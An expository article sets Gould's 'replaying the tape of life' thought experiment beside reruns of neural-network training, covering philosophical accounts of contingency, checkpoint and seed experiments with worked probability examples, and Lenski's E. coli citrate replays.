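# Replaying the tape of life and rerunning AI training as tests of contingency

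## One history of life, and training runs that can be repeated

Replaying the tape of life is a thought experiment in evolutionary biology about whether evolution, restarted from some moment in the distant past, would produce the same kinds of living things. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould named it in *Wonderful Life* (1989) and gave its best-known answer, that most of what interests us about life, including humans, would turn out differently. Nobody can run the experiment on life as a whole. But training a neural network is a computation, so machine-learning researchers can repeat it from the beginning or from a point partway through and compare the results.

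Researchers in both fields try to separate contingent traits from convergent ones. A trait is contingent, in one of several competing senses, if it would often be missing from a replay, and convergent if nearly all replays would produce it. Either label depends on where the replay starts and what is free to vary.

### Gould's thought experiment

Gould's fossils came from the Burgess Shale, a quarry high in the Canadian Rockies that Charles Doolittle Walcott of the Smithsonian Institution found in 1909. The rock is about 530 million years old and preserves soft bodies, which is rare. Its animals lived shortly after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically brief period when nearly all the major groups of modern animals first appear as fossils. Walcott classed every Burgess animal as an early member of a known group. Starting in 1971, Harry Whittington of Cambridge University, with Derek Briggs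 and Simon Conway Morris, redescribed the specimens and found many that seemed to fit no living group, including *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a nozzle on its head. Gould counted over twenty basic designs of arthropod, the jointed-legged animals that include insects and crabs, in the quarry, and only four of them lasted.

Those four groups may have survived because the others were badly built, in which case the same designs would win every time. Or they may have come through a catastrophe by luck, or because of some feature that had evolved for another purpose. Gould proposed the replay as an experiment to decide between these explanations. It would return to the Burgess seas, erase everything that happened afterwards, and let life run forward again. If each repetition strongly resembles the actual history, then that history more or less had to occur. It did not have to occur if the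 repetitions are all sensible but very different.

Gould put a number on the second possibility, a lottery. If ten designs out of a hundred survive, there are 100!/(10! × 90!), or about 17 trillion, ways to choose the ten. Under the first reading, every replay would produce the same survivors, whereas two replays of a fair lottery would almost never match. The figure counts possible outcomes and doesn't measure how likely each one is. Gould granted that some groups may have had an edge, though he thought nobody knew how to identify them.

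Gould connected the argument to humans through *Pikaia*, a ribbon-shaped Burgess animal about two inches long. It had a notochord, the stiff rod along the back that marks chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. *Pikaia* was rare in the quarry, and Gould thought that nobody judging from the Burgess evidence would have given it good odds of survival. Without it, he argued, there would be no fish, mammals or people, although he allowed that other, undiscovered chordates must have lived in the same seas. He doubted that a million replays from this starting point would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2017), the philosopher John Beatty stresses that a replay must start before the extinctions, with the whole Burgess fauna alive, to show whether *Pikaia* survived by luck.

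Gould made exceptions to this claim. He suspected that the origin of life on Earth was close to inevitable given the chemistry of the early oceans, and he expected physical law to fix some broad features of bodies, such as left-right symmetry in animals that move. He was less settled about intelligence than his reputation suggests. In his preface he calls the chance of anything like human intelligence in a replay vanishingly small, but near the end of the fourth chapter he writes that he does not know whether self-conscious intelligence in some form was predictable.

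*Replaying Life's Tape* (Sepkoski, 2016) traces the metaphor to computer simulations of the history of life that Gould and other paleontologists had worked on since the early 1970s. But no simulation could supply the evidence that Gould's argument needed, and critics noticed the gap. *Cambrian Conflict*, a 1998 review in American Scientist, calls Gould's interpretation of the fossils "highly contentious", and *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar* (Dresow, 2023) describes his case as strung together with threads of intuition.

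Others besides Gould face this difficulty, which one of his own examples illustrates. The Burgess Shale has about the same number of genera of two groups of marine worms, polychaetes and priapulids, but far more individual priapulids. Today there are some 8,000 species of polychaete and about fifteen of priapulid. Biologists could argue that the polychaetes were always going to win, perhaps because they later evolved jaws, but if the priapulids had won, biologists could have told an equally good story about the strengths of priapulids. Even a correct causal account of what happened does not give the quantity at issue, which is the share of possible histories in which it would have happened. One history proves only that this share is above zero, so the share could be 1 percent or 100 percent.

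If biologists named an outcome in advance and then observed it, they could fairly infer that it was more likely to be a common outcome than a rare one. But they usually pick outcomes from the record afterwards, and any record contains plenty of improbable ones. The problem is worse for intelligence, because only a history that produced it contains anyone to ask how likely it was.

We can still look for repetition within the one history of life. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, Orgogozo (2015) recommends dividing that history into episodes separated in space or time and comparing them. Gould made one such comparison. After the dinosaurs died out, giant flightless birds were among the large predators of Europe and North America, and mammals eventually displaced them. In South America, then an island, a different group of giant birds did at least as well as its mammalian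 rivals. Gould counted this as a legitimate replay that the birds won. The replay is a loose one, because the South American birds were not close relatives of the northern ones and their mammalian rivals were marsupials, so the two contests had different starting conditions.

### How a neural network acquires a habit

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose a small company builds a language model with ten million weights to answer questions about household repairs. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates an answer by repeatedly choosing a next token. The model works well enough, but it ends nine in ten answers with a question to the user, such as "Does that help?", which nobody asked for. This is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain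 way in certain circumstances, and the company wants to know where it came from.

Training begins with initialization, which sets the weights to small random values. At this stage the model's output is noise. The training text then arrives in batches, small groups of examples that the computer processes together. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, divide the work on each batch into three parts:

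- In the forward pass, the model computes its predictions, and the program scores them with a loss. For language models the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
- The gradient calculation finds, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
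- The weight update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In its simplest form the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) is a weight at step t, g(t) is its gradient on the current batch and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.480. Most real training programs also keep running averages of earlier gradients and use them to smooth the updates. These averages are part of the state of the optimizer, the component that carries out the step.

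The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. A training run is one complete execution, from the initial weights to the final model. Each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier batches, so the order of the data matters. A batch of customer-service chats will change the weights somewhat differently at step 500 than at step 50,000. Training resembles evolution in this respect, since a new mutation acts on an organism that earlier mutations have shaped.

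The random choices in training are pseudo-random. A program generates them from an arbitrary starting number called the seed, and the same program with the same seed generates the same sequence. The seed usually fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which researchers trained a network of 13.65 million weights on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, with 8,192 examples in each batch and 536 as the seed. The paper presents the run as an illustration of how training unfolds and recommends judging the model by results pooled over several seeds. A single run is hard to interpret for the same reason that a single history of life is.

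During a run, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. These are enough to examine the model's behavior at that stage, but continuing training exactly as before also requires the optimizer's state and the place in the data. Donaghy and colleagues record that place for their own model as the number of documents already taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random-number generator, and the partly filled stretch of text waiting for the next batch.

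Large language models first go through pretraining, a long stage in which they learn to predict text. Post-training then turns them into assistants. It typically includes fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with released checkpoints from every major stage of pretraining and post-training.

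Suppose the repair company kept its checkpoints too. At the end of pretraining, the model ended 3 percent of its answers with a question. Four hundred steps into post-training, the figure was 90 percent, although only a tenth of the sample answers ended that way. The checkpoints show when the habit developed. But because they all come from one run, they can't show whether those few samples would have had the same effect on a model with different initial weights, or whether something in the pretraining text had made the habit easier to learn.

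### What evolution and a training run leave behind

Evolution's record is far from complete. Fossils preserve mostly hard parts, and Gould cites a 1978 estimate that only 40 percent of the genera in a typical modern shoreline fauna could appear in the fossil record. Paleontologists know most fossil mammals only by their teeth. Living descendants also carry traces of their past. Whales have vestigial pelvic bones from ancestors that walked on land, and genetic differences between living populations help biologists reconstruct how lineages split. Lineages that died out left no such evidence. Even for the anole lizards of the Caribbean, a favorite subject of evolutionary biologists, there is no precise, full record of their history, according to American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017). A rare exception is the bacteria that Richard Lenski's laboratory has been freezing alive at intervals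 since its experiment began in 1988.

Motives leave fewer traces than bodies do. Evolutionary psychology explains human motives, such as sexual jealousy or a liking for sweet food, by past natural selection: people with the motive left more descendants, so it spread. Testing directly whether a motive was bound to evolve, or which ancestral conditions it depended on, would require many populations of early humans, some living under altered conditions for thousands of generations. But there is only one human lineage, and nobody can rerun it. Gould called *Homo sapiens* "an entity, not a tendency", by which he meant that our species arose once, from a particular small population, and that other early humans would not necessarily have reached the same point without it. A motive found in every society today is not evidence from many independent histories, because all living people share that ancestry.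 Experiments on living people can show how jealousy works now, but not whether it had to evolve.

A well-documented training run preserves its data, code, random seed and checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues published all the pretraining text for their model of 1.61 billion weights, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The *Apertus 1.5* (2026) release includes models, code, datasets and separate checkpoints for the stages of post-training. An outsider with materials like these and enough computing power can repeat the process, though small differences in how processors round numbers usually keep the second model from matching the first exactly.

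Most developers do not publish this much. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 open-source releases met the criteria for replicable data and for access to the training code, while none of the 27 whose developers had released little beyond the weights met either. The split is this clean partly because access to code and data also determined how the releases were grouped. The audit did not attempt any reruns, and it left out models whose weights are not public. The developers of those models may well have complete records, but then only they can run the training again.

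With these records, researchers can intervene in a run in three main ways. They can train again from the start with a new seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the batches but keeps the same data and code. They can fork the run by continuing from a checkpoint, such as the repair model at the end of pretraining, in two or more ways. Or they can perform a data ablation, removing or replacing part of the training data, such as the sample answers that end in a question, and training again to see whether the habit still appears.

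## What it means for a trait to be contingent or convergent

Suppose the repair company takes the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and continues training from it twice, using the same sample answers in a different order each time. Only one of the two resulting models ends its answers with a question. The company then runs post-training many times from each of two different checkpoints, and the habit appears in every run from one checkpoint and in none from the other. The company could fairly call the habit contingent after either experiment, but for different reasons. The first experiment shows that the checkpoint did not determine the outcome, while the second shows that the outcome can depend entirely on where training starts.

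### Unpredictability and causal dependence

Beatty distinguished two senses of contingency in Gould's writing in a 2006 article. In the unpredictability sense, an outcome is contingent if evolution may or may not produce it from the same starting point. Beatty imagines indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments whose descendants may still differ, because different mutations arise or the same mutations arise in a different order. In the causal-dependence sense, an outcome is contingent if it depends on earlier states, so that a different ancestor would have led to a different outcome.

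Some outcomes do not depend on the past in the way Gould meant. A marble resting at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from any point inside the rim, so its position does not show where it started. Gould thought that evolution was different, because ancestors limit the variations on which natural selection can work. Neither whales nor fish have legs, as one would expect of animals that swim. But whales descend from four-legged animals and fish do not, so only whales have the remains of a pelvis suited to walking.

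The two senses are compatible, and Beatty combines them by calling an outcome historically contingent if it needed its earlier states but those states did not guarantee it. The two senses also work against each other, because random mutation makes the future depend less on the past, while inherited limits on variation make it depend more. An experiment can therefore provide evidence for contingency in one sense but little evidence about the other.

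Gould described two kinds of replay without distinguishing between them. The philosopher T. Y. William Wong collects passages of both kinds in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*. In some, including a 1979 letter, Gould replays the tape from the same initial conditions, and he writes in *Wonderful Life* that contingency rules out repetition "even from an identical starting point". Elsewhere in the book, the replay begins from a start "altered by an apparently insignificant jot or tittle". Wong suspects that the difference did not matter much to Gould, since he expected a different outcome either way.

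### The determinist's objection

One objection to replaying from an identical start is that if the laws of nature fix everything that follows from a given state, the replay must repeat history exactly. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers makes this point in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*. He writes that, for a determinist, human intelligence is certain to appear in the replay, rather than vanishingly unlikely, because it appeared the first time.

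Wagenmakers sees three ways to rescue the thought experiment, each with a problem. First, the universe may not be deterministic, though it is unclear to him how much quantum effects would influence events as large as an asteroid strike. Second, the replay may start from a state that differs too slightly for any human to notice. A skeptic can reply that this altered state was never possible, so nothing follows from it about the actual world. Third, the question may be about what a human-like observer would have found plausible, such as an alien so far away that the light now reaching it left Earth in the age of the dinosaurs. This makes contingency a fact about someone's knowledge, whereas Wong and most others in the debate want it to be a fact about how evolution behaves.

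The most popular version of the replay begins from a slightly altered start. On this view, contingency is sensitivity to initial conditions, so small differences at the start lead to large differences at the end. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats contingency as a matter of degree, with more sensitive outcomes being more contingent. A determinist can accept this, because it does not require the same start to lead to different ends.

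Beatty replies that Gould meant sensitivity to initial conditions and something more, because such sensitivity doesn't explain how the small initial difference arises. If an experimenter makes *Pikaia* go extinct and replays the tape, the result may show that *Pikaia*'s survival mattered to everything afterwards, but not whether it survived by luck. Beatty prefers to compare Gould's replay to the film *Run Lola Run*, in which the heroine sets off three times after the same phone call. Chance encounters during each run introduce small differences, which grow into very different endings.

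He adds that altering the start raises its own problem, because in a deterministic world the actual past and laws could not have produced the altered event. Philosophers who analyze causes by imagining such alterations have therefore had to allow what they call minor miracles in their imagined worlds, though these are unnecessary if chance is real.

In 2006 Beatty denied that the unpredictability sense of contingency required any mysterious indeterminism. By 2016, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution*, he thought that it did require some form of indeterminism. Derek Turner, another philosopher of biology, has offered a reading that is neutral on whether it does. A coin toss, for example, is random in the sense that the process favors neither side. Over a long series of tosses about half come up heads, even if small physical influences fully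 determine how each one lands.

Turner's reading is enough for any replay anyone could carry out, because in practice "the same start" means the same in certain listed respects. A description of the Burgess seas might give the species, their numbers and the climate but leave out each animal's position. Many exact states fit that description, and they may lead to different futures even if each leads to only one. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* argues similarly that asking whether human history was bound to lead here means asking whether most of the possible paths lead here, and that this question makes sense even in a deterministic world.

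Running a neural network's training program again with nothing changed should give the same model, apart from small rounding differences, so researchers would learn almost nothing about whether a habit is contingent. They have to change something, but they can make the change themselves and know what it was.

### What a trait is contingent on

Causal dependence is a relation between two things, so calling a trait contingent is incomplete unless it specifies what the trait depends on. Trees, for example, look like a convergent form because tall, woody, long-lived plants with trunks have evolved many times in separate lineages. But every tree is a vascular plant, with internal tissue that carries water and nutrients, and the evidence suggests that vascular plants evolved only once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. The first vascular plants had no leaves or roots and did not resemble trees.

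Trees are convergent among vascular plants, but contingent on vascular plants existing. These claims don't conflict, because they are about replays that start at different times. If the replay starts after vascular plants have spread, we should expect trees. If it starts earlier, whether we should expect them depends on whether vascular tissue would evolve again, and the fact that it evolved only once is weak evidence about that.

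A trait X is contingent on an earlier feature Y if X would not have appeared without Y. X is convergent given Y if X usually appears once Y is in place and circumstances favor it. The similar body shape of several large marine predators fits both definitions. It evolved separately in sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, but all three are vertebrates, and the shape depends on having a spine. Squid and lobsters, which have no spine, hunt in the same seas and look nothing like them.

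The difficult part of this definition is establishing that a trait "would not have appeared without Y." Nobody has observed an Earth without vascular plants, and other plants might have evolved another way to grow tall. Early land life included an organism, usually classed as a fungus, that reached eight meters, and a small plant living on top of such an organism would have gained height without growing any wood. Listing the features that all trees share does not show which of them trees could have done without. In AI training, a data ablation can directly test whether a trait would have appeared without Y.

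A trait is also contingent on many things at once. Trees need vascular tissue, dry land and enough rain. The repair model's habit may depend on the sample answers, something in the pretraining text and the learning rate. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) covers the debate over whether successful science had to reach the results it did, and sorts the positions partly by what those results are supposed to be contingent on. The disputed claim that advanced AI systems would convergently seek power is hard to assess until its defenders say what they are holding fixed.

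### Where the contingency comes from

An account of contingency can say what a trait depends on without naming the process that sent history one way or the other. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, call an account source-dependent if it names that process and source-independent if it does not. "Sensitive to initial conditions" is source-independent because it describes a pattern that could occur in a war as well as in a lineage of worms. "Contingent because the mutations happened to arise in this order" is source-dependent because it names mutation as the process.

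Three candidate sources of contingency in evolution are mutation, genetic drift and unbiased species sorting. Mutation supplies the variations that selection acts on. Genetic drift changes how common a gene is for reasons unrelated to its effect on survival. In unbiased species sorting, species survive or die out for reasons unrelated to how well they suit their environment, as in Gould's lottery.

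The distinction matters for Gould's argument that, because life's history is contingent, natural selection working within populations cannot explain its large-scale shape. McConwell and Currie point out that this conclusion does not follow, because natural selection can itself produce contingency. Their example is the three-color vision of apes and many monkeys. One hypothesis is that it spread because it helped fruit-eating ancestors pick out ripe fruit. If so, its spread depended on the trait being heritable and on the ancestors already eating fruit. Changing either condition would have changed the outcome, yet both are part of the ordinary theory of selection. To support his conclusion, Gould also needed to show that the contingency came from something other than natural selection.

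Identifying the source of contingency can also resolve an apparent disagreement. Beatty, interpreting Gould, stresses mutation, while Turner stresses species sorting. McConwell and Currie suggest that the two may be explaining different patterns, with Beatty explaining changes within populations and Turner explaining the survival of whole lineages. If both mean to explain the large-scale pattern, they do disagree, and which process had more effect is an empirical question.

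In a training run, the initial weights, the order of the data and the rounding of numbers are all possible sources of contingency. Ten reruns that vary all of them at once may show that a trait is contingent, but not which source was responsible. To test whether it was the order of the data, a researcher has to fix the initial weights and shuffle only the order.

### Contingency as a probability

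Wong thinks most of these accounts omit the basic idea that a contingent outcome might not have happened. An outcome can depend on a particular past and still have been all but inevitable. He illustrates this with trains from London. The track to Paris runs through Lille, so arriving in Paris causally depends on passing through Lille. Arrivals are also sensitive to initial conditions, because neighboring platforms at St. Pancras station serve distant cities and a few steps in the wrong direction can put a passenger in the wrong country. Yet nearly all passengers reach their intended city because they read the signs.

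Contingency depends on two quantities. One is the probability that a process follows a given route, which Wong calls trajectory propensity. It is high for passengers going to Paris if signs at the station direct them to the usual line. The other is counterfactual robustness, or how well the outcome survives a disturbance. It is high if the passengers can still reach Paris by another line when the usual one is closed. Sensitivity to initial conditions concerns only robustness, so an account of contingency based on it alone would count many outcomes as contingent even though they were always likely.

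Wong's own account covers both. On this account, an outcome is contingent within a modal range, meaning the set of scenarios under consideration, if its objective probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. The probability is objective because it reflects how often the outcome would occur across those scenarios, not how confident anyone is.

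One of his examples shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose O can follow only from an event B, and B only from an event A. A has a probability of 0.4, B follows A with probability 0.3, and O follows B with probability 0.6. Before A, the probability of O is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.072. After A it is 0.18, and after B it is 0.6. If O could also come about by other routes, their probabilities would add to the total. Lenski's group found a similar rise in probability when they replayed the evolution of bacteria that had come to feed on citrate.

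On Wong's account, we can also test whether an event mattered by comparing the probability of the outcome across a range of scenarios that all include the event with its probability across a range that all lack it. If the two probabilities are equal, the event made no difference. A data ablation follows the same logic, with a set of training documents in place of the event.

In a stricter rival account, the philosopher Eric Desjardins calls an outcome path-dependent only if its probability depends on the path taken. Suppose a process moves first to one of two intermediate states, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and then from either state reaches one of two outcomes with even odds. Wong would call each outcome contingent because its probability is 0.5. Desjardins would not call it path-dependent, because the intermediate state does not affect that probability. Wong concedes that he has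 no decisive reason to prefer his own account. An experimenter can easily combine the two, using replays from one starting point to estimate Wong's probability and replays from several states to test whether the path changes it.

The quantity that a set of replays estimates can be written as

p = P(X | s, t, F)

Here p is the probability that trait X is present at a stated endpoint when the process restarts from state s at time t, with the named factors F held fixed and the rest varying. In a training run, s would be the model's weights and optimizer state, and t would be the position in the data. F might be the code, the learning rate and the set of documents, while the order of the documents varies. The definition also needs to specify how the other factors vary, because shuffling the documents and replacing them with others may give quite different values of p.

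If trait X appears in k of n independent replays, the estimate of p, the probability that X appears in a replay, is k/n, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). There is no agreed value of p above which a trait counts as convergent, so it is better to report the estimate than only to call the trait convergent.

Wong's thesis, *A Study of Evolutionary Contingency*, adds a measure for the sources. A source is strong if it favors no particular outcome and weak if it is heavily biased towards one. He measures this with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory:

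H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a fair lottery among eight species has 3 bits. Wong concludes that random mutation is not a strong source of contingency, because physical biases often make some mutations much likelier than others. He regards mass extinctions and some kinds of drift as the paradigm cases. This puts him at odds with the emphasis on mutation that Beatty found in Gould.

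The same formula works for a trait that is either present or absent, with p and 1 − p as the two probabilities. A trait that appears in 5 percent of replays has the same entropy, 0.29 bits, as one that appears in 95 percent, because the outcome is equally predictable in both cases. But by Wong's probability, the rarer trait is far more contingent. Entropy can't replace p because it measures how uncertain the outcome is without showing which outcome is more likely.

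### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher has a finished model with trait X and the checkpoints from its training run. She trains 100 models from the start with new seeds. She also restarts the original run 100 times from each of two checkpoints, one a quarter of the way through training and the other halfway through, shuffling the remaining data each time.

| Starting point | Replays with X | Entropy |
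|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| One quarter of training | 35% | 0.93 bits |
| One half of training | 95% | 0.29 bits |

All three rows have the same code, full set of documents and definition of X. They differ in the state from which training resumed and in how much training was left for chance to affect. X is contingent when measured from the start but close to convergent when measured from the halfway checkpoint, much as trees are once vascular plants exist.

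The first quarter of training had little visible effect on X. The 5-point difference between 30 and 35 percent could easily be noise, since its standard error is about 6.6 points with 100 replays in each group. Entropy rises slightly even though X became more common, but only because 35 percent is closer to 50 percent.

The figure rises by 60 points between one quarter and one half, which is far too much to be noise. Somewhere in that stretch, the run entered a state from which X was hard to avoid. The cause might be a few particular batches, a skill that X builds on, or a slow accumulation with no turning point. Three rows aren't enough to tell which, but restarts from checkpoints in between would show whether the change was sudden.

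Part of the rise could be due to the shorter training time remaining, since every trait becomes more settled as a run nears its end. The researcher can check this by extending the restarts from the halfway checkpoint until they have had as much further training as those from the quarter mark. If X still appears in 95 percent of them, the shorter time does not explain the rise.

The last row can also mislead, because she chose this run for ending with X. If the restarts vary the data in the same way as fresh runs do, then the probability of X at the halfway point, averaged over all fresh runs, must be 30 percent. So at most 32 percent of fresh runs (0.30 divided by 0.95) can be in a state as favorable to X as hers was, and most must have much lower odds by then. Someone who saw only the restarts from the halfway point of her run would conclude that this kind of training nearly always produces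 X, when it usually does not.

### How finely to describe the trait

All of these calculations assume that we can tell whether X has appeared, which depends on how X is defined. The category of eyes includes the compound eyes of insects, while the narrower category of camera eyes includes only those with an iris and a single lens. Vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) evolved camera eyes separately. Any replay that produces a camera eye also produces an eye, so an eye is at least as likely as a camera eye, and may be much more likely. A camera eye with the same three color pigments as ours can't be more likely than a camera eye of any kind.

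How we define a trait can also change what it is contingent on. If a tree is any tall, woody plant with a trunk, then tree ferns count, and trees are contingent on vascular plants. If a tree must also thicken its trunk in rings, tree ferns no longer count. The remaining trees are all seed plants, so trees in this sense are contingent on that smaller, later group.

Almost any trait counts as convergent if it is described loosely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of treating farming by humans and farming by ants as one trait that evolved twice. Few people would take this as evidence that a replay would produce anything like human farming. Conversely, if the description is detailed enough, no trait counts as having evolved twice.

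Whether a trait counts as contingent or convergent can depend on the level at which it is examined. McConwell and Currie compare the three-color vision of primates with that of the quokka, a small Australian marsupial. Both have three pigments, and to some extent both build them with the same developmental machinery inherited from early mammals. But quokkas eat grass, shrubs and leaves, and nothing suggests that their ancestors lived on fruit, so the fruit-based explanation for primates doesn't carry over. Studies of another marsupial, the dunnart, suggest that the pigments themselves may also differ from ours. Cuttlefish have a camera eye and signal to each other with elaborate patterns, yet they appear to be colorblind. McConwell and Currie think that inherited machinery explains the similarity between quokkas and primates better than selection alone does, and they count the case in Gould's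 favor, though they caution that it is only one case.

Dispositions have a similar problem because each one covers many situations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the repair company tests each rerun of its model on 200 harmful requests. Every model refuses the same 170. The other 30 are borderline, and each model refuses each of them independently with a probability of one half. A typical model refuses about 185 requests, and more than 99.9 percent of models refuse at least 175, so the disposition to refuse harmful requests is convergent by any reasonable standard. But refusal of a particular borderline request, such as one about getting past the lock on a gas meter, has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for a yes-or-no trait. The chance that two reruns treat all 30 borderline requests alike is about one in a billion.

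Neither description is uniquely correct, so the company should define X before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can make the model's caution look as stable or as accidental as it likes by choosing between the descriptions afterwards. The definition should include any cutoff, such as how many answers must end in a question for the model to count as having the habit. The right level of description depends on what the company needs to know. If it wants to know whether a retrained model will be about as cautious as the old one, the overall refusal rate is a good guide. If it is worried about the gas meter, it has to test that request on each new model.

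## Replaying bacterial evolution from frozen ancestors

To estimate how often a trait would appear in a replay, biologists need many populations that start from the same state. Bacteria make this practical because they reproduce several times a day, survive freezing and are small enough for millions to live in a small flask. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from a single ancestral strain. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how Lenski's laboratory has kept them going.

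Every day a researcher moves 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold and stop when the glucose runs out. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100), so a year of daily transfers produces roughly 2,400 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, and the frozen cells stay alive. The strain does not exchange genes and the flasks are separate, so all new variation comes from mutations within each population.

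By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, according to *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018). In 2022 the experiment moved from Michigan State University to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, where the daily transfers resumed.

The experiment allows two kinds of replay, which Blount and colleagues call parallel and analytic. In a parallel replay, researchers compare the twelve populations to see how often a trait evolves from the original ancestor. In an analytic replay, they thaw samples from several points in one population's past and let the bacteria evolve again to see whether the trait became more or less likely over time. The frozen samples correspond to saved checkpoints in AI training. Blount and colleagues consider analytic replays the closest thing to Gould's thought experiment.

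### What the twelve populations have in common

All twelve populations now grow faster on glucose, resume growth sooner after a transfer and have larger cells than their ancestor did. All of them also lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar, through similar DNA deletions. By 2008 researchers had found at least three genes with mutations in every population, although most of the genes they examined had no mutations in any. Mutations would rarely occur in the same few genes in all twelve populations by chance, so selection must have favored changes there.

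The mutations usually differ between populations. Two populations may both have a change in the same gene, but at different places in its sequence. The result is convergent if we compare genes, but mostly contingent if we compare the exact changes in the DNA.

The populations also differ in abilities that the experiment doesn't select for. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness (their rate of reproduction relative to a competitor) varied about a hundred times as much on the sugars maltose and lactose as on glucose. About half of the populations eventually evolved much higher mutation rates.

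One population, Ara–2, split into two types before generation 6,000, and both have survived since. One type grows faster on glucose but dies in larger numbers once the glucose is gone, and the other feeds on what the dead cells release. The second type's scavenging seems to depend partly on the loss of a regulatory protein's activity, which researchers had not seen in any other population by 2011. But many of the populations contain two or more coexisting lineages, so coexistence may be fairly repeatable even if the mechanism in Ara–2 is not. It is not yet clear whether the lineages usually coexist by similar means.

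Twelve replicates give only a rough estimate of how likely a trait is to evolve. A trait that evolves in 5 percent of replays would be missing from all twelve populations more than half the time, because 0.95¹² is 0.54. A trait that appears in all twelve might still have a probability of only about 78 percent, since a trait with that probability would appear in all twelve about one time in twenty.

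### The population that grew on citrate

The liquid in the flasks contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. The citrate is there because the recipe goes back to the microbiologist Bernard Davis, who added it in the 1940s to help penicillin kill bacteria in his own experiments. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell, but when oxygen is present it does not make the protein needed to bring citrate in. Biologists have long used this inability to help identify the species.

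The citrate was a large unused food supply. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to eat it. During that time each population produced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, so nearly every common single-letter change must have occurred many times in each population.

In January 2003, Tim Cooper was doing the day's transfer when he noticed that the population Ara–3 was much cloudier than the others. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it that March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Most of its cells could live on citrate, and they had mutations found only in Ara–3, which ruled out contamination.

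The restart unintentionally replayed only the trait's spread, because the frozen sample already contained citrate users. The researchers tested cells from older samples and found the first citrate users at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5 percent of the population. Their share rose to 19 percent by generation 32,500 and then fell to about 1 percent at generation 33,000, just before the population grew several-fold. The early citrate users were poor at using citrate, and their share probably fell because competitors had become better at using glucose.

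The long delay had two plausible explanations. The trait might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or it might have depended on mutations that Ara–3 had already acquired, in which case bacteria from later generations should evolve it more often than bacteria from earlier ones.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from the ancestor and from 15 later points in Ara–3's history. They used clones, each grown from a single cell. In their first experiment, the clones evolved under the usual daily transfers for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food and waited several weeks. Blount's dissertation reprints the paper and its counts:

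| Replay | Cultures | Citrate users | Generations of the clones that produced them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) | 0.0085 |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Plates, 45 days, more cells | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) | 0.0823 |

The statistical test compares the average generation of the successful clones with the average expected if all clones were equally likely to succeed. In the daily-transfer experiment, the average was generation 31,750, compared with an expected 24,917. A computer reassigned the successes at random a million times to see how often chance alone would produce an average that late. The largest experiment gives the weakest evidence by itself, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. Combining the three results gives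 a p-value below 0.0001.

None of the 852 cultures from generation 15,000 or earlier produced citrate users, while 17 of the 2,360 from generation 20,000 onward did. Cultures within each experiment had a similar opportunity to evolve, so extra time can't explain the difference. Ara–3's earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely, but even the later cultures evolved it less than 1 percent of the time.

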